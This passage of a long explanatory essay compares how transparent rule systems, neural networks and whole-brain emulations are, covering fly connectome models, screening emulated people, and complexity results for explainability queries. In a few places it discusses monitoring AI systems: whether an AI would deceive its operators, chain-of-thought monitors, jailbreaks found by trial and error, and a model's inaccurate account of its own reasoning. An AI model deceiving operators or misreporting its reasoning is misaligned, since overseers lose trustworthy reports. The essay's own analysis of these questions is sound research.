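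Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks. They used an artificial network, the teacher, to stand for a brain. A second network, the student, had the same connections but was not given the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as their gains. The researchers trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the others. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a circuit for movement in larvae and the other from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

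The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a connectome often fails to determine a network's activity, even when the network's task is known. But recordings from a small number of neurons can supply the missing information. In the example above, seeing the neuron's activity fall from 1 to 0.9 in a single step would be enough to work out its gain. The number of recordings needed depends on how complex the network's overall pattern of activity is, rather than on how many neurons it has. Without the connectome, the student network could not predict the activity of unrecorded neurons.

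A known task can also supply much of the missing information, at least in the fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron with training on a visual task, and could predict how neurons across the system respond. They argue that this approach is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to few others, as in real brains. It also helps that researchers have a good idea of what the fly's visual system is for. Researchers would have no such task for training a model of most parts of a human brain.

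The makers of an emulation have to choose the undetermined gain of every neuron, perhaps by guessing. The gains are then in the file, and an inspector can run the emulation to find out exactly how it will respond to any input. But the inspector cannot tell from the file whether the original person would have responded the same way. An inspector who only wants to know whether the emulation is safe to use may not need to know this, but most arguments for trusting an emulation rely on its resemblance to someone people already trust.

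### Biological labels and computational labels

A good connectome has a label for every part, which a trained neural network lacks. The preprint of the male fly map, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), sorts 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types, or about 14 per type. It also marks the neurons that express two genes involved in sex differences. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that just under 5 percent of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes, but that 12 percent are wired differently.

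These labels describe what a neuron looks like, what it connects to and which genes it uses. Decomposability requires labels that describe what each neuron contributes to the computation, and these are common only for sensory and motor neurons, such as "sugar-sensing neuron" and "motor neuron that lifts the proboscis". The neurons that connect these two have names such as Phantom, Scapula, Roundup and Usnea, which don't describe their roles in a fly's decision to eat.

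Labels that seem to describe a function can also be misleading. Phantom is inhibitory, but activating it makes a fly extend its proboscis. Its effect, like that of the third rule in the hollyhock list, depends on what other parts have already done.

Another example is the circuit flies use to groom their antennae, in which a neuron called aBN1 triggers grooming. aBN1 receives 103 synapses from one group of sensory neurons in the antennae, JO-CE, and 78 from another, JO-F. An inspector who read only these numbers would expect both groups to activate aBN1, JO-CE somewhat more strongly. When Shiu and colleagues ran their model, JO-CE activated it strongly but JO-F did not, and recordings from living flies showed the same. JO-F also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, and when the researchers silenced those three in the model, JO-F did activate aBN1. This inhibition is a likely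 reason for JO-F's failure to activate aBN1, but nobody has yet tested the explanation in a fly.

Some parts of the fly's brain do have clear computational labels. Mineault describes a ring of neurons that works as a compass: a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The circuit's layout matches the quantity it represents, so an inspector can read the fly's heading from the position of the activity. It is unclear how much of a human brain is like this. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar across flies and drives much of their behavior, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning. An inspector could therefore reuse many labels from one emulated fly on the next, but might have to label large parts of each emulated person's brain from scratch.

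Even a single neuron may be too complicated to count as a simple part. Shiu and colleagues treat each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs, but real neurons have branches that can process signals before they reach the cell body. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to reproduce the responses of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. If a faithful emulation required that much detail, its smallest labelled parts would themselves be networks, and an inspector would have to explain each one.

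Labels also do not make an emulation simulatable. If an emulation updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, a person doing one update per second by hand would take 35 days to work through one second of the worm's activity and 40 years for one second of the fly brain model's. Access to a running emulation is useful because the computer does these calculations, so the inspector can study questions such as which neurons a response to sugar depends on. This method worked well for feeding in flies because the researchers knew which neurons to stimulate and which one to watch. Nobody knows which neurons in a human brain an inspector would have to watch to detect dishonesty.

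### Screening an emulated person

An inspector might not need to find those neurons. People judge one another's honesty without looking inside anyone's head, and they could judge an emulated person's honesty by talking to them. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an emulation would be much easier to screen for safety than an AI built from the ground up, because psychology and psychiatry could help diagnose antisocial tendencies. He adds that brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor mistakes in an emulation might do little harm, and that an emulated person would already have human values such as compassion if the original did.

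If Eth is right, emulations have the advantage in black-box evaluation, where no one examines the internals. An emulated person could then be easier to assess than an AI even if the emulation's internals were harder to understand.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* disputes the advantage, arguing that people can see far more of the internal states of language models than of human minds, and will have put much more effort into designing and testing the models. It also questions whether humans are especially trustworthy, and whether a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in the very strange situation of being an emulation.

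An inspector could read every state of a running brain emulation, just as with a language model. Researchers have more experience with language models because they already have them, have built tools for them and can test those tools. Emulations might eventually match this advantage. It is also smaller than it sounds, since Anthropic's tracing captured little of Claude's computation.

The point about testing is stronger. Inspectors can put a language model through thousands of situations, restarting it each time so that it remembers none of the others. Psychologists cannot do this with people, but inspectors could do it with an emulation, so Eth's comparison would change again once emulations existed. Inspectors could combine psychological tests with repeated trials from the same saved state, if they thought it acceptable to treat an emulated person that way.

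The analysis also raises a problem for Eth's claim that small mistakes are harmless. Common drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how people think and feel, and they seem to act largely on the processes by which synapses change over hours and days, which are the processes researchers understand least. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for them might be, in the words of the analysis, "effectively drunk or insane". Psychologists would probably notice drunkenness, but they might miss a gradual change in someone's loyalties, particularly if it began months after the screening.

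Neither side presents data on how well screening works. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 100 candidates for emulation would abuse the position, and screening rejects 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 candidates, 20 dangerous ones and 8,910 safe ones would pass, so screening would reduce the risk of choosing a dangerous candidate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 450. That would be a useful improvement when hiring one person, but less reassuring if someone then made a million copies of one candidate who had passed, because all the copies would share whatever the screening had missed.

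The real rates could come from several kinds of study. Researchers can already measure how well psychological tests predict what ordinary people do when they unexpectedly gain power over others. If the predictions are poor, the tests are unlikely to do better with emulations. Once emulations exist, psychologists could test people before scanning, test their emulations afterwards, and follow the emulations long enough to see whether the scores still predict their conduct. They would have to repeat this after any modification, because a test that works on people may not work on a sped-up or altered mind.

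To settle the comparison with AI, inspectors would need to make the same prediction about both an emulated person and an AI system, such as whether it will deceive its operators when it has a strong reason to. They should have equal time for each and make each prediction twice, once from conversation alone and once with access to the internals. Eth's position requires only that their predictions be more accurate for emulated people than for AI systems overall. The reply about visible internal states holds only if access to a language model's internals improves the predictions enough to outweigh what psychologists can learn from talking to an emulated person.

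## The computational cost of answering questions about a model

An inspector can write a program that answers one question about a model, such as which facts about an applicant were enough to settle a decision, without working through the model by hand or finding a meaning for every part. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose comparing classes of models by how much computation such questions, which they call explainability queries, take. They consider one class more interpretable than another for a given query if the query is computationally easier to answer for models in that class.

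This definition mostly supports the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. However, later work using the same approach grouped ordinary rule lists with neural networks, contrary to the usual ranking.

### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the solving time grows as the input gets larger. A problem can be solved in *polynomial time* if the solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Trying every combination of yes-or-no features is much slower, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Four features have 16 combinations, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

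A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in this class, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would lead to one for all the others. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Proofs that a query is hard rely on this assumption or a similar one.

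Three more labels describe other kinds of hard problem. Solving a *coNP-complete* problem means deciding whether something holds in every case, and a proposed counterexample is easy to check. Solving a *#P-complete* problem means counting the solutions, which can be much harder than finding one. In a *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problem, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as solving a coNP-complete problem.

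### Three questions about one flower

A hollyhock needs deciduous foliage (x1) together with either heart-shaped leaves (x2) or both large flowers (x3) and a light green stem (x4), so the flower (1, 1, 0, 0) is one. Barceló and colleagues study three main queries:

- *Minimum change required* is the smallest number of features that someone must flip to change the answer. For this flower it is one, since removing either x1 or x2 turns the yes into a no.
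- A *minimum sufficient reason* is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the answer, whatever the other features are. For this flower it is x1 and x2.
- *Counting completions* means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes. With nothing fixed, 5 of the 16 inputs do. With x1 fixed at 1, 5 of 8 do.

The rule list, the tree and the neuron compute the same function, so each query has the same answer for all three. Large models of these types differ in how much computation it takes to find the answers. The table also includes the simpler task of checking whether a given set of features is sufficient.

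| Query | Decision diagrams | Single neurons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches may rejoin. The diagrams in the table never test the same feature twice on one path. Every query is harder to answer for multilayer networks than for diagrams, and every query except counting is harder for them than for single neurons. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is easier for single neurons than for diagrams, but counting is harder, so neither is easier overall.

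### Why diagrams and single neurons swap places

The hollyhock neuron outputs yes when 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 is at least 5. For the flower (1, 1, 0, 0), the sum is exactly 5. Changing x1 would lower it by 3 and changing x2 would lower it by 2, while changing x3 or x4 would raise it. To find a minimum sufficient reason, a program fixes features one at a time, starting with the one that could lower the sum most, and stops when changing the remaining features cannot bring the sum below 5. Here it fixes x1 and then x2. This method works for any single neuron because the effect of changing one feature on the sum does not depend on the other features.

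Features in a tree have no such order. A sufficient reason has to rule out every leaf with the opposite answer, and the hollyhock tree has three leaves labelled no. A flower reaches the first if it lacks x1, so the reason must include x1. It reaches the second if it has x1 but lacks both x2 and x3. The flower (1, 1, 0, 0) has x1 and lacks x3, so the reason can rule out that leaf only by including x2. This also rules out the third leaf, which only flowers without x2 can reach.

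In a large tree, one feature may rule out many leaves, including some that other features also rule out. A program can quickly check whether a given set of features rules out all the wrong leaves. But 100 features form about 17 trillion sets of ten, and Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a smallest set that works is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

Counting the inputs that get a yes is easy in a tree because every input ends at exactly one leaf. The hollyhock tree has a yes leaf after two tests, which accounts for 4 of the 16 inputs, and another after four tests, which accounts for 1, so the total is 5.

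For the neuron, a program has to count how many combinations of the weights 3, 2, 1 and 1 add up to at least 5. It can add one weight at a time and keep a tally of how many combinations produce each sum. The only possible sums are 0 to 7, so the tally stays short. But if the weights are long numbers, nearly every combination may have its own sum, and the tally can double in length with each feature. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is then as hard as the counting version of the knapsack problem, which asks how many selections of items stay within a weight limit.

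The gap between diagrams and single neurons is smaller in practice than the table suggests. Counting for a single neuron takes only polynomial time when the weights are small whole numbers. Even when the weights have many digits, a program can quickly estimate the count to within any chosen percentage. Neither result holds for multilayer networks, so the last row of the table leaves out a real difference between them and single neurons.

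### A hard problem inside a readable network

To prove that a query is hard for networks, researchers take a problem already known to be hard and build a network that encodes it. For minimum change required, Barceló and colleagues use vertex cover. An example of this problem is placing cameras at as few of a town's junctions as possible, so that every street has a camera on at least one end.

A network for this problem can have one input per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera. It has one hidden neuron per street, which computes

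max(0, 1 − a − b),

where a and b are the inputs for the street's two ends. The result is 1 if neither end has a camera and 0 otherwise. The output neuron gives a yes if all these results add up to 0.

With no cameras, the answer is no. The smallest number of inputs that must flip to change the answer to yes equals the smallest number of cameras the town needs. If the streets are AB, AC, BC and CD, one camera at C covers every street except AB. A second camera at A or B covers AB, so the minimum change is two inputs.

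This is easy to see for four streets. But a program that could quickly find the minimum change for every network could also quickly solve the camera problem for every town, and every other problem in NP.

The camera network is about as readable as a network can be. Each input represents a camera at a particular junction and each hidden neuron represents a street with no camera, so the network is decomposable in Lipton's sense. The query is still hard to answer because the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

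The camera network has only one hidden layer, so depth does not explain the difficulty either. To compare shallow and deep networks, Barceló and colleagues used a finer measure of difficulty that treats the number of flips as small. The camera problem is manageable by this measure. If ten cameras are enough, a program needs about 1,000 (2¹⁰) steps for each part of the town. For general networks, the difficulty can grow with depth. If a further assumption from complexity theory holds and the weights do not have too many digits, the minimum-change query is strictly easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36.

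### Rule lists on the same side as networks

Audemard and colleagues extended the comparison to more queries and more kinds of model, including two standard rule formats. One is the ordered list, like the hollyhock rules. The other is the DNF formula, an "or" of "and" clauses, such as "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3 and x4)". Their nine queries have these answers for the hollyhock example, starting where necessary from the flower (1, 1, 1, 1), which has all four features:

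| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Using only 1s that this flower has, which inputs keep its answer with the fewest 1s? | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Which features are sufficient, with none to spare? | x1 and x2, or x1, x3 and x4 |
| What are the nearest inputs with the other answer? | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| How many inputs get a no? | 11 |
| Which inputs are they? | A list of the 11 |
| Do all hollyhocks have x1? | Yes |
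| Is any feature irrelevant to being a hollyhock? | No |
| Can gaining a feature stop a flower from being a hollyhock? | No |
| How many features separate this flower from the most different hollyhock? | 2 |

For decision trees, a program can answer all nine questions in polynomial time or, when the answer is a long list, at least produce each item after a polynomial wait. Audemard and colleagues proved that all nine are NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for DNF formulae, ordered rule lists, two kinds of tree ensemble (models that combine the votes of many trees) and two kinds of neural network.

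The camera problem can also be written as a rule list. Each street has a rule such as "if there is no camera at A and none at B, no", and the list ends with "otherwise, yes". This list is as easy to read as the hollyhock list, but finding the nearest input that gets a yes is as hard as it was for the network.

Audemard and colleagues rely on an even more basic difficulty. Finding out whether a rule list ever gives a yes can be NP-complete, because the list can encode any problem of satisfying many conditions at once. In the town example, a yes is obviously possible because someone could put a camera at every junction, but it would not be obvious if other rules forbade certain combinations of cameras.

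DNF formulae fail partly because Audemard and colleagues set a strict test, which requires a query to be easy for both answers. Finding an input that gets a yes is easy, since satisfying any one clause is enough, but finding one that gets a no is hard.

They see their results as formal support for the intuition that decision trees are interpretable and other classifiers are not. The usual ranking is different, because it puts rule systems in general ahead of networks. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) investigates what makes queries about rules hard to answer. The queries it studies become manageable if there are few rules, but keeping each rule short does not help in general. This is reassuring for a list of ten rules but probably helps little with MYCIN's 500, because the computation such methods need can grow very steeply with the number of rules.

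MYCIN and Cyc also have features that these lists lack, such as rules that use other rules' conclusions. These features cannot make the worst case easier, because a system that allows them can also hold a plain list.

This is consistent with the complete traces that rule systems produce. When a list classifies the flower (1, 0, 1, 1), the trace records that x1 is present, x2 is absent, and x3 and x4 are present. These four facts are a sufficient reason, and finding them took only the five checks needed to classify the flower. But x2 is not needed, since a flower with x1, x3 and x4 is a hollyhock with or without it. In a long list, it is hard to remove every fact that made no difference, but an inspector who accepts a longer explanation than necessary can get one with almost no extra computation.

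### Two kinds of smallest explanation

Audemard and colleagues find that all nine queries they study are easy to answer for decision trees, while Barceló and colleagues find that a minimum sufficient reason is hard to compute for them. Both are right, because finding a minimum sufficient reason is not one of the nine queries.

The first query in the table comes closest to asking for a minimum sufficient reason. Audemard and colleagues call its answer a minimum-cardinality explanation, which is a complete input that gets the same answer as the original, has 1s only where the original does, and has as few 1s as possible. Its other features are all 0, whereas with a minimum sufficient reason the answer must stay the same whatever values the other features take.

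For (1, 1, 1, 1), both queries return x1 and x2. For (0, 1, 1, 1), which is not a hollyhock, the minimum-cardinality explanation is (0, 0, 0, 0), which has no 1s and gives an inspector very little information. The minimum sufficient reason is the absence of x1, because no flower without deciduous foliage is a hollyhock.

A program can find a minimum-cardinality explanation in a tree by working up from the leaves and keeping the best path at each branch, because it needs only one suitable path to a leaf with the right answer. To find a minimum sufficient reason, it has to rule out all the leaves with the wrong answer using as few features as possible.

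The second query in the table is also easier than it sounds, because it asks for a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, not the smallest one. A program can start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient. For (1, 1, 1, 1), if it drops x2 first, it must keep x1, x3 and x4. If it drops x3 and then x4, it ends with x1 and x2. Both results are correct answers to the query, but only the second is a minimum sufficient reason. Whether a decision tree passes therefore depends on whether "smallest" means that no feature can be removed or that no smaller sufficient reason exists.

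Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review results on counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different answer, and semifactual explanations, which describe how far it could change and keep the same one. They find that computing these explanations is hard in many cases, and prove that under certain assumptions even approximating them is hard. They also discuss what this means for policymakers who want to regulate explanations, since a rule that required companies to find the smallest possible change could require something none of them can reliably compute.

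### Questions about one case and about all cases

The queries that Barceló and colleagues study concern one input at a time, but an inspector may be more interested in the model as a whole. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares queries about single inputs with queries about the whole model. In the global version of the sufficient-reason query, the program looks for a smallest set of features that is sufficient for every input, so the other features never affect the output.

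| Smallest sufficient set | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Single neurons | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For diagrams and multilayer networks, a question about all inputs is easier to answer than a question about one. A single input can have several sufficient reasons from which no feature can be removed. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) has two, and the number can be enormous. Bassan and colleagues proved that there is only one such reason for all inputs together. It contains exactly the features that change the answer for at least one input, so the program can check the features one by one instead of searching through sets of them. For the hollyhock function, it would find that all four features belong.

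For a single neuron, the hard part is checking whether a feature can affect the output. In the hollyhock neuron, the light green stem has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 5, so the stem matters only if the other features can add up to exactly 4, which they can, since 3 + 1 = 4. With many features and weights with many digits, the question becomes whether any selection of the other weights adds up to a value within a narrow range, which is a version of subset sum, a well-known hard problem. By this measure, a single neuron then has no advantage over a multilayer network.

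The global version is closer to what the auditor needed in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story about a bank. To find out whether an applicant's address ever changes the decision in a tree with a million tests, a program could compare each leaf that approves with each leaf that rejects, looking for two paths that conflict only on the address. There would be at most about 250 billion pairs, which a computer could check. The tree therefore does well when judged by the computation this query needs, even though a person would take weeks to read it.

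Requiring features to be sufficient for every possible input is so strict that, in practice, nearly all of them may have to stay in the set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes this requirement with probabilities. Suppose someone picks a flower at random, then picks a second at random from those that match it on certain features. The score of those features is the probability that both flowers get the same answer. If all sixteen combinations are equally likely, x1 alone scores 77 percent, x1 with x2 scores 91 percent, and only all four features together score 100 percent.

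Adding a feature to the set never lowers this score. So if a program removes features one at a time until removing any other would bring the score below a chosen level, no smaller subset of the remaining features can reach that level.

The same method of dropping features one at a time can fail for a single input. The flower (1, 0, 1, 1) gets a yes, as do 31 percent of all flowers. Among flowers that, like this one, lack heart-shaped leaves, only 12.5 percent get a yes. Fixing that feature makes a yes less likely, so the method may stop too early. For a single input, the problem is NP-hard even for decision trees.

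Bassan and colleagues also prove that the global version takes polynomial time for any model, including a large neural network, if the program uses a stored set of inputs instead of all possible ones, because it only has to run the model on each stored input and then work with the outputs.

This result is useful, but it complicates measuring transparency by computational cost. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so a system whose internals are hidden would score as well as an open one. An inspector could apply it to a brain emulation without knowing anything about neurons. The guarantee also covers only the stored inputs. If a model misbehaves in response to a rare combination of features that the set lacks, the explanation won't show it.

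### Finding circuits inside a network

All these queries are about how a model's answer depends on its input, but people who study the insides of networks often want to know which neurons are responsible for an answer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, apply the same kind of analysis to circuits. One of their queries is to find a sufficient circuit of limited size, which is a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input when the other neurons are removed.

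Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, and some of the circuit queries are harder still. Restricting them to shallow networks does not generally help. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the hard queries remain hard under several kinds of approximation, such as accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest or an algorithm that is right with high probability. Even a network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets of neurons.

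Some more modest queries are easy to answer. Suppose a program removes neurons from a working network one at a time until a removal changes the output. The neurons present just before that removal form a sufficient circuit, and the last neuron removed is one the circuit needs. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. It may contain many neurons that do nothing useful, so it is a poor summary of how the network works, but finding it reveals a place where an intervention would have an effect.

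Researchers can also accept the worst case and try to solve the problems that come up in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an automated search for circuits in vision models with provable guarantees. The search uses neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove statements about every input in a specified range. Verifiers could also help with questions about input features. Bassan and colleagues point out that finding the smallest set of features sufficient for all inputs takes about as many verifier runs as the network has features. For a single input, the number of runs may grow exponentially.

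### What a cost comparison can and cannot settle

If the usual beliefs about complexity are right, a proof that a query is hard for networks means that no fast method works for every network. The query may still be easy for most networks that people train. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for the properties of a model that determine the difficulty in practice, as Ordyniak and colleagues later did for rules. Audemard and colleagues say that only experiments can show how hard their queries are in practice. Conversely, a polynomial-time method can be too slow to use on a large enough model.

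These results also compare classes of models with no limit on model size, so they cannot be used to rank two particular models, such as one hospital's decision tree and another hospital's network. If the network has only 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all roughly one million combinations and answer every query about inputs in seconds, even though the queries are hard for networks in general.

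Model size further complicates the comparison, because running time is measured relative to the length of the model's description. Suppose the town has 20 separate streets with no junctions in common. The camera rule list then has 21 rules, but any equivalent decision tree needs more than a million leaves. A method that is fast relative to the size of the tree may take longer than a slow method applied to the list. Some of the advantage of trees therefore comes from their longer descriptions, and converting a list into a tree to make queries easier can cause this growth.

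The proofs mostly cover models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. Bassan, Amir and Katz report that many of their results carry over to features with continuous values. But a language model's input is a long text, and it is unclear what an inspector would learn from a smallest sufficient set of words. Such a set must fix the output whatever the other words are. Changing a single word can turn a sentence into nonsense, so this requirement covers many inputs that nobody will ever type.

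The definition also ignores whether people can use an explanation, as Barceló and colleagues admit. They present their work as a study of how a formal notion matches common beliefs, not as the correct definition of interpretability. A computer may take a fraction of a second to find an explanation that lists 300 features, which no one could use. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) call a model explainable if a program can find explanations efficiently, and interpretable if every decision has a short one.

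For the hollyhock function, no decision needs an explanation of more than three features, and five explanations cover all sixteen inputs:

- yes, because x1 and x2 are present
- yes, because x1, x3 and x4 are present
- no, because x1 is absent
- no, because x2 and x3 are absent
- no, because x2 and x4 are absent

Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for models with any number of features. If every decision has an explanation of at most three features, 54 explanations are enough to cover all decisions. Decision trees of limited depth always have explanations of limited length, because the tests on the path to an answer explain it. Linear models, rule lists, tree ensembles and neural networks may need explanations that grow in proportion to the number of features. A minimum sufficient reason for a single neuron's output can therefore be easy to compute but too long to read.

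The result also depends on the query, as the swap between diagrams and single neurons shows, so a claim about computational cost has to specify the query. Barceló and colleagues would prefer a definition that did not depend on particular queries, but they call finding one a challenge for future research.

No comparable results exist for brain emulations. The closest work is a conference presentation, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023). It proves that explaining cognition through neural circuits would remain computationally hard even if all the practical obstacles were gone, and that approximation does not solve the problem. But its proofs treat biological networks as abstract graphs, and Adolfi and colleagues write that we cannot draw conclusions from such results about finding circuits in artificial networks. The proofs do not directly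 cover emulations either, because an emulation has detailed equations for its neurons and its state changes as it runs. Even the minimum-change query would need a new definition for emulations, since the same input can produce different responses depending on what the emulated person remembers.

In the fly brain model, silencing all 127,400 neurons one at a time, as Shiu and colleagues did with 200 of them, would be tedious but possible. If the feeding response fails only when two particular neurons are both silent, an inspector who knows nothing else about the circuit might have to try about 8 billion pairs. For groups of ten, there are more than 10⁴⁴ possibilities. The connectome would rule out most of them, since many neurons have no path to the motor neuron in question, but nobody has proved how much such knowledge shortens the search in a fly, let alone in a human brain.

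## Transparency relative to a safety question

A system's transparency can be judged only relative to what the inspector wants to know. Barceló and colleagues proved that decision diagrams and single neurons swap rank depending on the question, and the same thing happens outside complexity theory. A mechanic may find a car easy to inspect for worn brakes and almost impossible to inspect for a fault in its software.

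A commenter on the forum version of Muehlhauser's post wondered whether people who pursue transparency have forgotten that its purpose is safety. The commenter suggested other routes to safety, such as designing systems whose results are easy to check. Checking that a program has put 1,000 numbers in order takes only 999 comparisons, and reading the program wouldn't make this faster. But reading it would help someone find the rare lists that slow down a program such as quicksort.

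### A definition

Take a system S, a question Q about it, and an inspector with stated access and tools. Let

E(S, Q, ε) = the least effort with which the inspector answers Q with an error rate of at most ε.

Let E₀(S, Q, ε), the black-box baseline, be the least effort the same inspector needs when given only the system's inputs and outputs. The system is transparent with respect to Q to the extent that E is smaller than E₀. Effort can be measured in hours of work, computation or money, as long as the comparison uses the same unit throughout. If no amount of effort brings the error down to ε, E is infinite.

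The error rate has to be measured across a range of systems, because an inspector shows skill only by distinguishing systems that have the property from systems that lack it. If the only system tested happens to lack the property, someone who answers "no" without looking gets the right answer with no effort.

False alarms and misses may also matter to different degrees. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if having the model try again takes few resources. An inspector deciding whether to release a system might also accept false alarms, but not many misses.

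Someone who only needs an answer should compare E and E₀ and use whichever method takes less effort. Eth hopes that conversation is enough to judge an emulated person's honesty. If it is, E₀ is small, but that does not make the emulation transparent.

### Dangerous inputs

The table compares the three architectures on five safety questions. The verdicts are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements. The comparison is between systems that do the same job, which has been possible only for fairly narrow jobs.

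| Question | Rule system | Neural network | Brain emulation | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any input on which it does X? | Search the rules or prove that there is none | Prove it for small networks, otherwise try inputs | Try inputs from saved states | Rule systems, if small or built for proof |
| What does it believe about X? | Look it up or try to derive it | Look for features, or ask | Ask | Rule systems if X is one of their terms, otherwise none |
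| What is it trying to achieve? | Read the current goal | Look for features, read written reasoning, test | Interview and test | Rule systems, for written goals |
| Why did it act as it did this time? | Read the trace | Trace part of the computation | Replay the run with neurons silenced | Rule systems |
| How will it behave after learning or modification? | Read the change, then rerun old cases | Train a copy and test it | Run a copy forward and test it | Rule systems for small edits, none for learning |

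For the first question, suppose a payment program takes 30 yes-or-no inputs and pays without a signature on exactly one of the roughly one billion combinations. Someone who tests combinations at random, without repeating any, will need about 540 million tests on average to find it. If the program is a short rule list, an inspector can check whether each rule that approves payments requires a signature, either in its own conditions or because an earlier rule rejects everything unsigned.

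Engineers do this kind of checking on real software. Muehlhauser lists flight control systems, pacemakers and operating system kernels among the programs that they have formally verified, at least in part. But he quotes Bowen and Hinchey (1995), who say that even in a project often cited as a major application of formal methods, developers used them on only about a tenth of the system.

An inspector can prove that a program does or doesn't do something only if that behavior can be expressed in the program's own terms. MYCIN's facts and rules can be combined to express "prescribes tetracycline to a child under eight", but probably not "misleads the user".

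Neural network verifiers can answer such questions for small networks and limited ranges of input. Language models are far too large for them, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰⁰ possible prompts of 40 tokens. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the only way to find a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions, was by trial and error. He hoped that looking inside models would eventually let developers block all jailbreaks systematically.

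Testing is the only method available for an emulation, and the relevant input includes everything the emulated person remembers. Rule systems are therefore more transparent on this question, but only slightly once they are large. The camera problem in the previous section is just as hard to solve when written as a rule list.

### Beliefs and goals

Muehlhauser's remark that one can ask a Bayesian network what it "believes about X" concerns the second question. Suppose that a network has one node for infection and one for fever. It stores that 10 percent of patients have the infection, and that fever occurs in 80 percent of those who have it and 10 percent of those who don't. An inspector asks how likely infection is in a patient with a fever:

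(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47 percent.

No node contains the number 47. This is what one commenter meant by saying that Bayesian networks can answer queries that correspond to no single node.

Suppose a logical system contains the rule "everyone with the infection has a fever". If the inspector adds that a patient has a fever, the system can prove neither that the patient is infected nor that the patient isn't, since other illnesses cause fever too. When a proof fails, the inspector may not know whether the rules leave the matter open or the theorem prover ran out of time, as Cyc's did.

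The commenter who objected that a Bayesian network might have no node for X thought logical rules had an advantage here. One can prove that X in some formal model is equivalent to a term in the logical language, then work out what the rules imply about that term. This is a real advantage, since nobody has a comparable proof for a pattern of activity in a neural network. But the proof only connects one formal expression to another, and a person still has to judge whether the formal model matches what people mean by X. MYCIN's rules refer to *E. coli* but don't include the fact that it is a bacterium, so an inspector who asked what they imply about bacteria in general would miss what they imply about *E. coli*.

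Muehlhauser compared 100,000 rules with 100,000 nodes, and at that size the Bayesian network's advantage is less clear. Calculating exact probabilities in a large network with many connections can be as hard as the counting problems in the previous section. An inspector would often have to accept an approximate answer, though even that may be more useful than a proof that never finishes.

Nobody names the concepts in a trained neural network in advance. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3 percent of them. An inspector who wants to know what the model believes about X can look for a feature that represents X, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent X.

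An inspector can ask a language model or an emulated person about any X that people can put into words. However, the answer is another output, so it counts toward the black-box baseline, and it may be wrong for the same reason that Claude's account of its arithmetic was wrong.

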